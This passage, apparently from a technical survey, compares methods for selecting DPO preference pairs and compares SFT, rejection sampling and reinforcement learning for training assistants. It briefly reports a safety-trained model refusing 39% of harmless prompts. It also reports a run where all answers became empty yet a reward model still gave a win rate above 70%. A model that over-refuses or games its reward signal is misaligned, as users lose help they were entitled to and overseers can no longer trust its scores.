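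Results on UltraFeedback varied with the model and the training method. With Llama-3-8B and DPO, the selected third had an AlpacaEval win rate of 17.7%, compared with 13.5% for a random third and 18.2% for all the data. The high-variance third did worst, at 8.6%. With Mistral-7B, the selected third, a random third and the full dataset all scored between 6.6% and 6.9%.

The selected third did much better with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need a reference model. Llama-3-8B scored 25.2% when trained on the selected third, 17.5% on all the data, and only 4.9% on a random third, close to the 4.0% it scored before preference training. The training settings may therefore have suited a small random sample badly, which would exaggerate the benefit of selection.

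The method can reduce labelling costs because it can choose prompts before anyone labels the answers. Lee and colleagues estimate that one human preference label costs about $0.67 and that generating a reference answer for scoring costs about $0.005. At these prices, scoring 10,000 prompts and labelling a third of them would cost about $2,300, compared with $6,700 for labelling them all.

### Where the rules conflict

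Selective DPO and the implicit part of BeeS rank pairs in much the same way, because the loss −log σ(*m*) falls as the margin *m* rises. Qi, Xu and Jin rank by the same kind of margin but choose pairs from the opposite end of the ranking. The Alignment Data Map instead measures how good the answers are, without using the label.

| Pair | BeeS | Selective DPO | Small reward gap | Alignment Data Map |
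|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference, label looks right | Keep | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Two good answers, small difference | Usually drop | Depends on the cut-off | Keep if there is room | Keep |
| Two poor answers, small difference | Usually drop | Depends on the cut-off | Keep if there is room | Drop |
| Clear difference, label looks wrong | Drop | Drop | Keep first | Drop |

The experiments conflict too. On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues got very poor results from the pairs with the most negative implicit margins, while Qi, Xu and Jin did slightly better with pairs from that end than with random ones. The choice of selector model may explain this. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on a sample of the same dataset, so a negative margin meant that a pair went against the dataset's general pattern. Qi, Xu and Jin's selector got its preferences from another source, so a negative margin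 may only have meant that the two sources favored different responses.

Qi, Xu and Jin also tested Selective DPO, and with length correction it did no better than choosing pairs at random on any of their four datasets. But they kept only 10% of the pairs, while Gao and colleagues used 50% for UltraFeedback. The easiest tenth is probably mostly trivial pairs, and Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too few pairs lowered performance.

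Some of the remaining conflict may come from differences between the models being trained. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimated how much training on each pair would help with other pairs. They compared the gradient of the pair's loss, ℓ(*d*), with the gradient of the average loss on a validation set:

$$\text{influence}(d) \approx \nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla_\theta\, \ell(d)$$

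A positive value means a training step on the pair should also lower the validation loss. The researchers divided 5,000 pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. With the lowest third, the loss on a separate test set rose. With the highest third, it fell at first and then rose, because the models became very confident about a few test pairs and worse on many others. Only the middle third lowered the loss steadily.

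Calculating influence for the 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a 1-billion-parameter model. The practical version of the method, LossDiff-IRM, took five minutes. It replaces influence with two simpler measures, the implicit margin and the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and under a model trained on the validation set. It keeps pairs in the middle range on both. After training on the 64% of UltraFeedback training pairs that LossDiff-IRM chose, Llama-3.1-8B won 87.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons against its own SFT version. It won 78.4% after training on all the pairs, 75.9% after training on a random 64%, and 83.8% when a reward model chose the pairs.

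The selected pairs also varied between models, overlapping more within a model family than between families. Zhang, Wang and colleagues concluded from this that a pair's value depends on the model. The BeeS results suggest that this dependence is limited, since pairs chosen with a small Llama model also worked well for Mistral and Qwen models.

In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, the results also depended on the starting model. For the SFT model, choosing the pairs with the most similar answers gave win rates 6 and 11 points below BeeS. For the official assistant, the difference was less than 2 points. A model that already handles clear cases may learn more from subtle ones.

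The meaning of a large margin can also depend on how much the model has trained. The selector in BeeS has trained on only 2,000 pairs, so a large margin suggests that the label fits a general pattern. LossDiff-IRM measures margins after a full pass through the training pairs, so a large margin may mean that the model has already learned the pair. It therefore makes sense for BeeS to keep pairs with large margins and for LossDiff-IRM to drop them.

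Most of these methods reject pairs with strongly negative margins. They differ mainly in how many easy pairs they keep, and the best number probably depends on the model, the number of pairs and when the team measures the margins. Only the Alignment Data Map directly addresses the separate question of whether close pairs should have good answers.

### Combining several datasets

A team can also filter several public datasets and combine the results. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) did this with five datasets, including UltraFeedback and TuluDPO, which has about 270,000 pairs. A language model rated the prompts, and a reward model compared the answers. In four of the datasets, the reward model agreed with the label on only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of these disagreements are probably the reward model's mistakes.

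Their first filter kept pairs that had a well-written prompt that wasn't very easy, a preferred answer that scored higher than the rejected one, and a high enough score for the preferred answer. After removing duplicates, they had 170,000 pairs. They then added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and programming, followed by 3,000 requests for information or reasoning with less well-written prompts. The final collection, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B:

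| Test | SFT only | TuluDPO | First filter | UltraMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 50.1 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 56.0 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 46.8 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 72.5 | 80.4 | 79.4 | 81.1 |
| MATH (difficult mathematics) | 12.1 | 22.7 | 21.2 | 23.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 57.9 | 67.2 | 65.6 | 69.1 |

The first filter slightly raised the average, but the average would have fallen without the TruthfulQA test. The filter apparently removed pairs useful for programming, mathematics and following instructions.

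UltraMix beat TuluDPO on average with all eight models tested. This is good evidence that the collection is useful, but weaker evidence for the filter. UltraMix includes pairs from four other datasets, so the added variety may explain its better results. The researchers also chose the extra pairs after seeing which benchmark scores had fallen, then tested the result on the same benchmarks. A random sample of 190,000 pairs from the combined datasets would be a more informative comparison than TuluDPO alone.

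A much smaller number of pairs can still improve an assistant. After fine-tuning Mistral-7B on 6,000 examples chosen by the Deita filter, Liu and colleagues trained it further with DPO on 10,000 pairs. Its MT-Bench score rose from 7.22 to 7.55, and its AlpacaEval win rate, which was not corrected for length, rose from 80.78% to 90.06%. Because these figures only compare the model before and after DPO, they don't show that the 10,000 pairs are as good as a larger set.

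### Random pairs in online training

In online DPO, the model writes new answers during training and a judge labels pairs of them. If labels are expensive, it may be worth choosing which pairs to label. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a common way to do this, active preference learning, which picks the prompts where the model is least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest absolute difference in implicit reward.

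The researchers gave random and active selection the same number of labels and training steps. They used datasets for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and models with up to 7 billion parameters. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, an old, weak reward model, to GPT-5. After training, the researchers measured each model's win rate against its SFT version, using the judge that had labelled its training pairs. They also measured its change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

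These are some of the harmlessness results, averaged over three random seeds:

| Judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
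| DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |

In the harmlessness experiments, active and random selection each had the higher win rate in six of the 12 combinations of judge and model. Random selection won all three comparisons judged by GPT-5-mini, the strongest judge in this part of the study. Active selection took 181 seconds per round of labelling and training, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection.

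For accuracy, the results are less favourable to random selection than the paper's title suggests. Active selection had the better accuracy change in eight of the 12 combinations. Where random selection had large average losses, results varied widely between seeds because some runs collapsed and others didn't. Active selection avoided these collapses, so it may help protect against a weak judge, though choosing a better judge would probably take fewer resources.

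The experiment also shows how misleading a win rate can be. In one run with Beaver, a reward model for safety, Gemma-2B's answers became shorter and shorter. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%.

These results are compatible with the gains from filtering a fixed dataset. Active selection chooses pairs before they are labeled, so it can't remove mislabeled ones, whereas BeeS and Selective DPO can use the labels to find suspicious pairs. Oh and colleagues also tested only one active method, and the model being trained wrote all the candidate answers, so even randomly chosen pairs were relevant to what it was currently writing.

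### Is a subset enough?

The best-supported claim is that a subset can match the full dataset on win rate. Subsets chosen by BeeS, Selective DPO and LossDiff-IRM all did so on UltraFeedback with more than one model, and those chosen by BeeS and LossDiff-IRM also beat random subsets of the same size. But these results rely heavily on one dataset, models with at most 14 billion parameters, and model judges. Results were less consistent on the other datasets in these studies. On the dialogue data, for example, BeeS scored 90.3% with 2,000 pairs, while the full dataset scored 92.0%.

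There is much less evidence that **a subset preserves other abilities**. The main results for BeeS, Selective DPO, LossDiff-IRM and the Alignment Data Map are win rates and judges' scores, which can rise while a model gets worse at mathematics or programming. UltraMix had the broadest test, and its first filter lowered several scores. Training Llama-3.1-8B only on a dataset of programming pairs raised its HumanEval score from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on a test of school science from 55.0 to 45.1.

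Selection can cause similar problems for reward models. When Qi, Xu and Jin trained one on the 10% of a dataset with the smallest reward gaps, its accuracy at judging reasoning was 69.9%, compared with 75.6% for a random 10% and 77.2% for the full dataset. A team that used this reward model to select data would pass the weakness on to its assistant.

The claim that **a subset covers rare or sensitive cases** has had the least testing. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, address part of it with a method for combining safety datasets. They represent each pair by the difference between a model's internal representations of the two answers. From this they calculate a strength $q_i$ for each pair and a similarity $K_{ij}$ between pairs, and choose a set *S* that makes the following quantity large:

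$$\log\det(L_S), \qquad L_{ij} = q_i\, q_j\, K_{ij}$$

For two pairs with a strength of 1 and a similarity of $K$, the determinant is $1-K^2$. This is 0.96 if $K$ is 0.2 and only 0.10 if $K$ is 0.95, so the method avoids near-duplicates. It also looks for directions particular to each dataset, so that the largest dataset doesn't determine the whole selection.

The researchers selected 30,000 of 259,000 pairs, or 11.6%, which took less than 24 minutes. They then measured how often the models resisted attempts to make them produce harmful answers:

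| Training pairs | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 61.6% |
| Random 30,000 | 81.1% | 69.2% |
| DOG-DPO's 30,000 | 96.6% | 77.3% |
| All 259,000 | 97.7% | 74.4% |

Variety was important to this result. Selecting pairs only by strength raised the success rate of one kind of attack from 10.5% to 25.5%, and of another from 2.9% to 21.4%. A filter that scores each pair separately can therefore leave out whole types of attack.

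A safety dataset should also teach an assistant to answer harmless requests, not only to resist attacks. Llama-3.1-8B trained with Selective DPO blocked almost every attack but refused 39% of the harmless prompts in one test set. Zhang, Nian and colleagues report a "utility" score, but it covers only TruthfulQA and a test of toxic language, so it gives little evidence of whether the assistant remained helpful. Llama-3.2-3B scored 57.6 on this measure when trained on the selected pairs and 60.3 when trained on all of them.

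DOG-DPO's experiments also used datasets of only safety pairs, but sensitive requests may be rare in a general dataset. If 20 of 60,000 pairs deal with self-harm, a random 10% will contain two on average and none about 12% of the time. A filter based on margins could remove all 20 if its reward model scores a detailed answer above a careful refusal. In BeeS, selecting by external margins did worse than random selection on the helpful and harmless dialogues, so this is a realistic concern.

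A cautious team can set the sensitive pairs aside before filtering and have people check their labels. For the rest, it makes sense to start by removing pairs where both a reward model and a small model trained with DPO on a sample of the data score the rejected response above the chosen one. If the team needs a smaller set, it can compare a subset of clear pairs with a subset of moderately difficult ones, using quotas for subjects such as programming and mathematics. Each subset needs testing against random pairs and the full dataset, using win rate, ability benchmarks and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

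## Comparing the result with an assistant trained by reinforcement learning

Most public comparisons can't show what a team gives up by building an assistant by one of these routes instead of using reinforcement learning, because the assistants compared also differ in several other ways.

### Setting up a fair comparison

LIMA's win over DaVinci003 may partly reflect their different base models. A commercial product usually differs from a small-data model in more than the base model. Its developers may have collected over a million human comparisons, trained the model in many rounds and used private prompts, and they seldom publish the details. A small-data model may lose to such a product because its base model is weaker, or win because the product is old.

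A fair comparison starts from one base model, fine-tunes it once, and trains every version from there with the same prompts and the same preference pairs:

| Version | How it uses the preference pairs |
|---|---|
| SFT only | It doesn't use them |
| Rejection sampling | A reward model trained on the pairs picks answers for further SFT |
| DPO | The model learns from the pairs directly |
| PPO | The same reward model scores new answers throughout training |

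The gap between SFT and the other versions shows how much the preference pairs help. The gap between rejection sampling and PPO is a better measure of what reinforcement learning adds, because both use the same reward model. The team should tune each method separately and record how many answers each one generated, since a method may score higher just by sampling more.

The versions then need five kinds of test:

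- **Helpfulness**, judged by people or a length-corrected model judge, but not by the reward model used in training
- **Unfamiliar prompts**, of kinds missing from the training data
- **Refusals**, with harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous
- **Variety**, both among several answers to one prompt and among answers to different prompts
- **Retained abilities**, such as knowledge, mathematics and programming.

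The controlled studies below each cover only part of this list.

### Open-ended help: SFT, best-of-16 and RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of LLaMA-7B on summaries of Reddit posts. The first was fine-tuned (SFT) on about 120,000 posts with summaries. The second was the SFT model trained further with PPO against a reward model, which was itself trained on 64,000 human comparisons. The third, best-of-16, used the SFT model without further training to write 16 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked one. Best-of-16 shows what selection can achieve, but a model trained on selected answers usually gains only part of the benefit, as happened with RAFT.

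GPT-4 compared each summary with a reference summary. Best-of-16 won most often, followed by RLHF and then SFT. The order was the same on news articles, which the fine-tuning data did not include. All three did worse on news by similar amounts, so RLHF's advantage over SFT there came from its higher initial win rate.

On the news articles, RLHF improved people's ratings less than GPT-4's. In a check on 25 articles, people preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 30% of the time, and the SFT model's summary equally often. GPT-4 chose the RLHF model's summary 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8%. The sample is tiny, but part of the measured gain may reflect GPT-4's bias.

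For general instructions, Kirk and colleagues tested existing models from the AlpacaFarm project, also built on LLaMA-7B. RLHF came first, best-of-16 second and SFT last on all three sets of prompts. The first set resembled the training prompts, the second, AlpacaEval, drew on other sources, and the third required several linked steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance. RLHF had a clear lead in robustness only on the third set, and this result is the study's best evidence that reinforcement learning helps with unfamiliar requests.

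The instruction experiment is hard to interpret for two reasons. The SFT baseline learned from the answers of DaVinci003, which OpenAI trained with PPO, so it had already benefited indirectly from reinforcement learning. RLHF models also tend to write longer answers, and the win rates are not corrected for length.

Best-of-16 beat RLHF on summaries but lost to it on instructions, so neither way of using a reward model was better overall. However, best-of-16 must generate 16 answers to every user request, which takes a lot of compute.

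### The loss of variety

RLHF had a much clearer effect on variety. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of the same post, and separately one summary each of many posts. These are the scores for a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta's older OPT family, where higher means more varied:

| Measure | SFT, same post | RLHF, same post | SFT, different posts | RLHF, different posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
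| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as the SFT model's. With LLaMA-7B, RLHF also slightly reduced variety across posts. Best-of-16 did not reduce it, so the reward model alone can't explain the reduction.

Losing variety does little harm to a user who wants one good summary. It matters more for fiction and brainstorming, and for self-training, where a selector needs different answers to choose from. Strengthening the penalty that keeps the RLHF model near the SFT model lowered both variety and quality.

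The loss of variety may not extend to longer answers. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models, possibly because their measures suit short texts. The loss may also be avoidable. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a variant of RLHF designed to preserve variety. On MT-Bench, the variant's answers were more varied than those of standard RLHF, and GPT-4 scored them higher for all three models tested.

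### Mathematics: rejection sampling against reinforcement learning

Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison, because a program can check the final answer. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on problems from a collection of about 860,000, and tuned the settings of every method. In each iteration, RAFT and the reinforcement learning method GRPO drew four answers to each of 1,024 problems. The table shows average accuracy on three tests:

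| Method | Training signal | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Correct answers only | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Correct answers only, with limited updates | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Repeated DPO | Pairs of answers | 48.8 | Not reported |
| REINFORCE | Correct and wrong answers | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Correct and wrong answers | 52.5 | 26.9 |
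| GRPO | Correct and wrong answers | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the Qwen model and 0.8 on the Llama model, even though it trained only on correct answers. Unlike RAFT, it adjusts for answers that the model wrote before its latest updates. It weights each token by how much more likely the token has become since then, and stops training on the token once that increase reaches a set limit. Using the weights without the limit did worse than plain RAFT.

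GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, became popular after its use in training DeepSeek-R1. It compares each answer with the others to the same problem. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer *i*, the answer's weight in training is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. If one of four answers is correct, GRPO gives it a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the weights are zero and GRPO skips the problem.

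When all four answers to a problem are wrong, the version of REINFORCE tested makes each of them less likely without having a better one to favour. Xiong and colleagues found that skipping such problems accounted for most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE, while dividing by the standard deviation hardly mattered. When they changed REINFORCE to skip problems where the answers were all wrong or all correct, it scored 56.4 and 28.5, about the same as GRPO. Wrong answers seem most useful when the model has also answered the same problem correctly.

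RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed and fell behind. The proposed explanation is that training only on successes quickly makes the model's answers less varied, so it finds fewer new solutions. A comparison could therefore favour rejection sampling if the runs are short and reinforcement learning if they are long.

These results don't show that two or three large rounds of self-training would match GRPO. Every iteration used new answers from the latest model, so this version of rejection sampling had much of the benefit of fresh samples. The results also provide little evidence about open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer.

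SFT and reinforcement learning may also improve different things. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an SFT version and a version of that model trained further with reinforcement learning. SFT increased the share of problems the model solved at least once in many tries, while reinforcement learning mainly made it more accurate on a single try. But the SFT version learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the difference may come from the stronger teacher rather than from SFT.

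### Retained abilities and unfamiliar tasks

Training on a new task can damage abilities the model already had. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on new tasks with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, using many settings. Among models equally accurate on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had lost less of their earlier ability.

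The best predictor of the loss was how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by the KL divergence. The amount of change in the model's parameters didn't explain it. Suppose a model solves a problem with answer A 30% of the time, with answer B 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Most of the successes sampled during reinforcement learning are A, so the trained model could end up solving the problem every time, with A 97% of the time and B 3%, a divergence of 1.2 nats. SFT on a dataset that contains only B would also make the model solve the problem every time, but with a divergence of 4.6 nats.

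In this example, rejection sampling would produce the same result as reinforcement learning, because it also trains on the model's own successes. The danger is therefore greatest when the training answers come from people or other models and are written in ways the model would rarely choose. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a small model that was already an assistant, so the effect may differ for a base model, which has to change its behaviour anyway.

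Recent work attributes much of SFT's apparent failure to generalise to its training data. Some researchers hold that SFT memorises its training examples while reinforcement learning teaches general skills. On tests of decision-making, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traced the apparent memorisation mainly to training examples that all used the same prompt wording. SFT with varied prompts and written-out reasoning matched or beat reinforcement learning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that SFT could generalise better than reinforcement learning when it had a carefully mixed dataset and the same number of sampled answers. The mixed data covered more of the less common ways to solve a problem.

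These findings weaken the case against SFT, but they also mean that SFT needs more data. An SFT dataset built from as many sampled answers as a reinforcement learning run uses is no longer small.

### Llama 2: rejection sampling first, PPO afterwards

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest published account of a developer moving from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. Meta began with public instruction data, then set aside millions of those examples in favour of a smaller, better set from its own contractors, stopping at 27,540. When the team checked 180 examples by hand, the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the contractors', so they moved most of the effort to collecting human preferences for reinforcement learning.

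Contractors compared over a million pairs of answers, in weekly batches. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It kept collecting comparisons of the newest models' answers so that the reward models stayed accurate.

Meta then trained five versions of the assistant, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4, it used only rejection sampling, using the best reward model available at the time to select responses.

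Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated answers for this. Meta trained the smaller models on the selected answers, so these models learned from a stronger model rather than by self-training. A developer with one good large model can produce several cheaper assistants this way, but Touvron and colleagues didn't measure how much the smaller models gained.

The loop also caused a problem in V3, which was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing poems that rhyme. Each version through V3 had learned only from answers written by the previous one. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training set and reports, without giving figures, that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance. The best sampling temperature also changed between versions. For an RLHF version, it was 1.2 to 1.3 when sampling 10 to 100 answers,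 so a team that keeps its first setting may get too little variety later.

After V4, Meta applied PPO to the model that rejection sampling had produced. PPO generated only one answer per prompt, but each answer came from the most recently updated model. In rejection sampling, all the answers in a round came from the model at the start of that round.

Meta's own reward models rated the assistant above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3, before Meta had used PPO. Those reward models had also selected the assistant's training answers, so the result may overstate its performance. With GPT-4 as the judge, the assistant's advantage was smaller, but its latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. In a human evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, none of which covered programming or reasoning, the largest model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%.

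Llama 2 is good evidence that rejection sampling can improve an assistant substantially. It doesn't show that rejection sampling alone caused the improvement, since each new version also benefited from more comparisons and better reward models. It is also a poor precedent for working with small datasets, because Meta needed over a million preference labels even though it avoided PPO for most of the project.

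### What developers do now

Current recipes mix these methods. Lambert describes the 2024 Tülu 3 recipe as SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs, and reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. The preference stage made the model much better at chat and somewhat better at other skills. The reinforcement learning stage mainly improved skills such as mathematics. In the experiments by Djuhera and colleagues, training on Tülu 3's preference pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B's average benchmark score by about four points.

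DeepSeek-R1's developers reversed Meta's order by running reinforcement learning before rejection sampling. They started with SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, then ran reinforcement learning until the scores levelled off. Next, they used rejection sampling on the resulting model to build an SFT dataset of about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them general requests, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

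Many developers in 2026 train separate specialist models, each with SFT and a lot of reinforcement learning, and then teach their skills to a single model. The single model writes its own answers and learns from the specialists' predictions for those answers. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten each.

The computing power used for reinforcement learning has grown quickly. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the time used to pretrain its base model. By 2026, a single experiment on how to scale up reinforcement learning could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours.

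Some developers still stop after SFT and DPO. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two Japanese models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained this way with no reinforcement learning stage. On Japanese benchmarks, they performed about as well as strong open models. The developers wanted outsiders to be able to reproduce every step, and they used only openly licensed models to help build the training data, which ruled out GPT, Claude and Llama. The models' performance also depended on 12 trillion tokens of pretraining, so the result shows that a competitive assistant can be built without reinforcement learning, but not that DPO is an equal substitute for it.

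Lambert is more sceptical of shortcuts. He says many papers after ChatGPT proposed limited SFT as an approximation to RLHF, but later work repeatedly found RLHF and related methods hard to do without. He adds that doubts about RLHF lasted longest among open groups, which couldn't afford $100,000 to $1 million for data. However, his "related methods" include DPO, so this is a stronger argument for using preferences than for using reinforcement learning.

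### Weighing the costs

The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists unstable training, sensitivity to settings and memory use among the practical problems of RLHF. With the largest Llama 2 model, one PPO iteration took about 330 seconds, and Meta ran 200 to 400 iterations, or 18 to 37 hours. Generating text was about 20 times slower than it should have been until engineers changed how the machines stored the model during that step.

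Supervised methods avoid much of the work PPO requires. They also let a team trace an unwanted behavior to particular training answers, delete them and train again. With PPO, the model generates new answers throughout training, so a team has to save them as it goes and can't simply remove a few afterwards.

Reinforcement learning uses the failures that rejection sampling throws away. It also keeps scoring new samples from the current model, which helps only if the scores are reliable. DPO learns from rejected answers too, but a fixed set of pairs can't include the new mistakes the model starts to make during training.

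A team that already has a reward model can try rejection sampling first and then run PPO on the resulting model, as Meta did. The proper comparison for PPO is another round of rejection sampling that generates as many answers. For mathematics or programming, GRPO is worth trying on problems the model sometimes solves, because its attempts will include both successes and failures.
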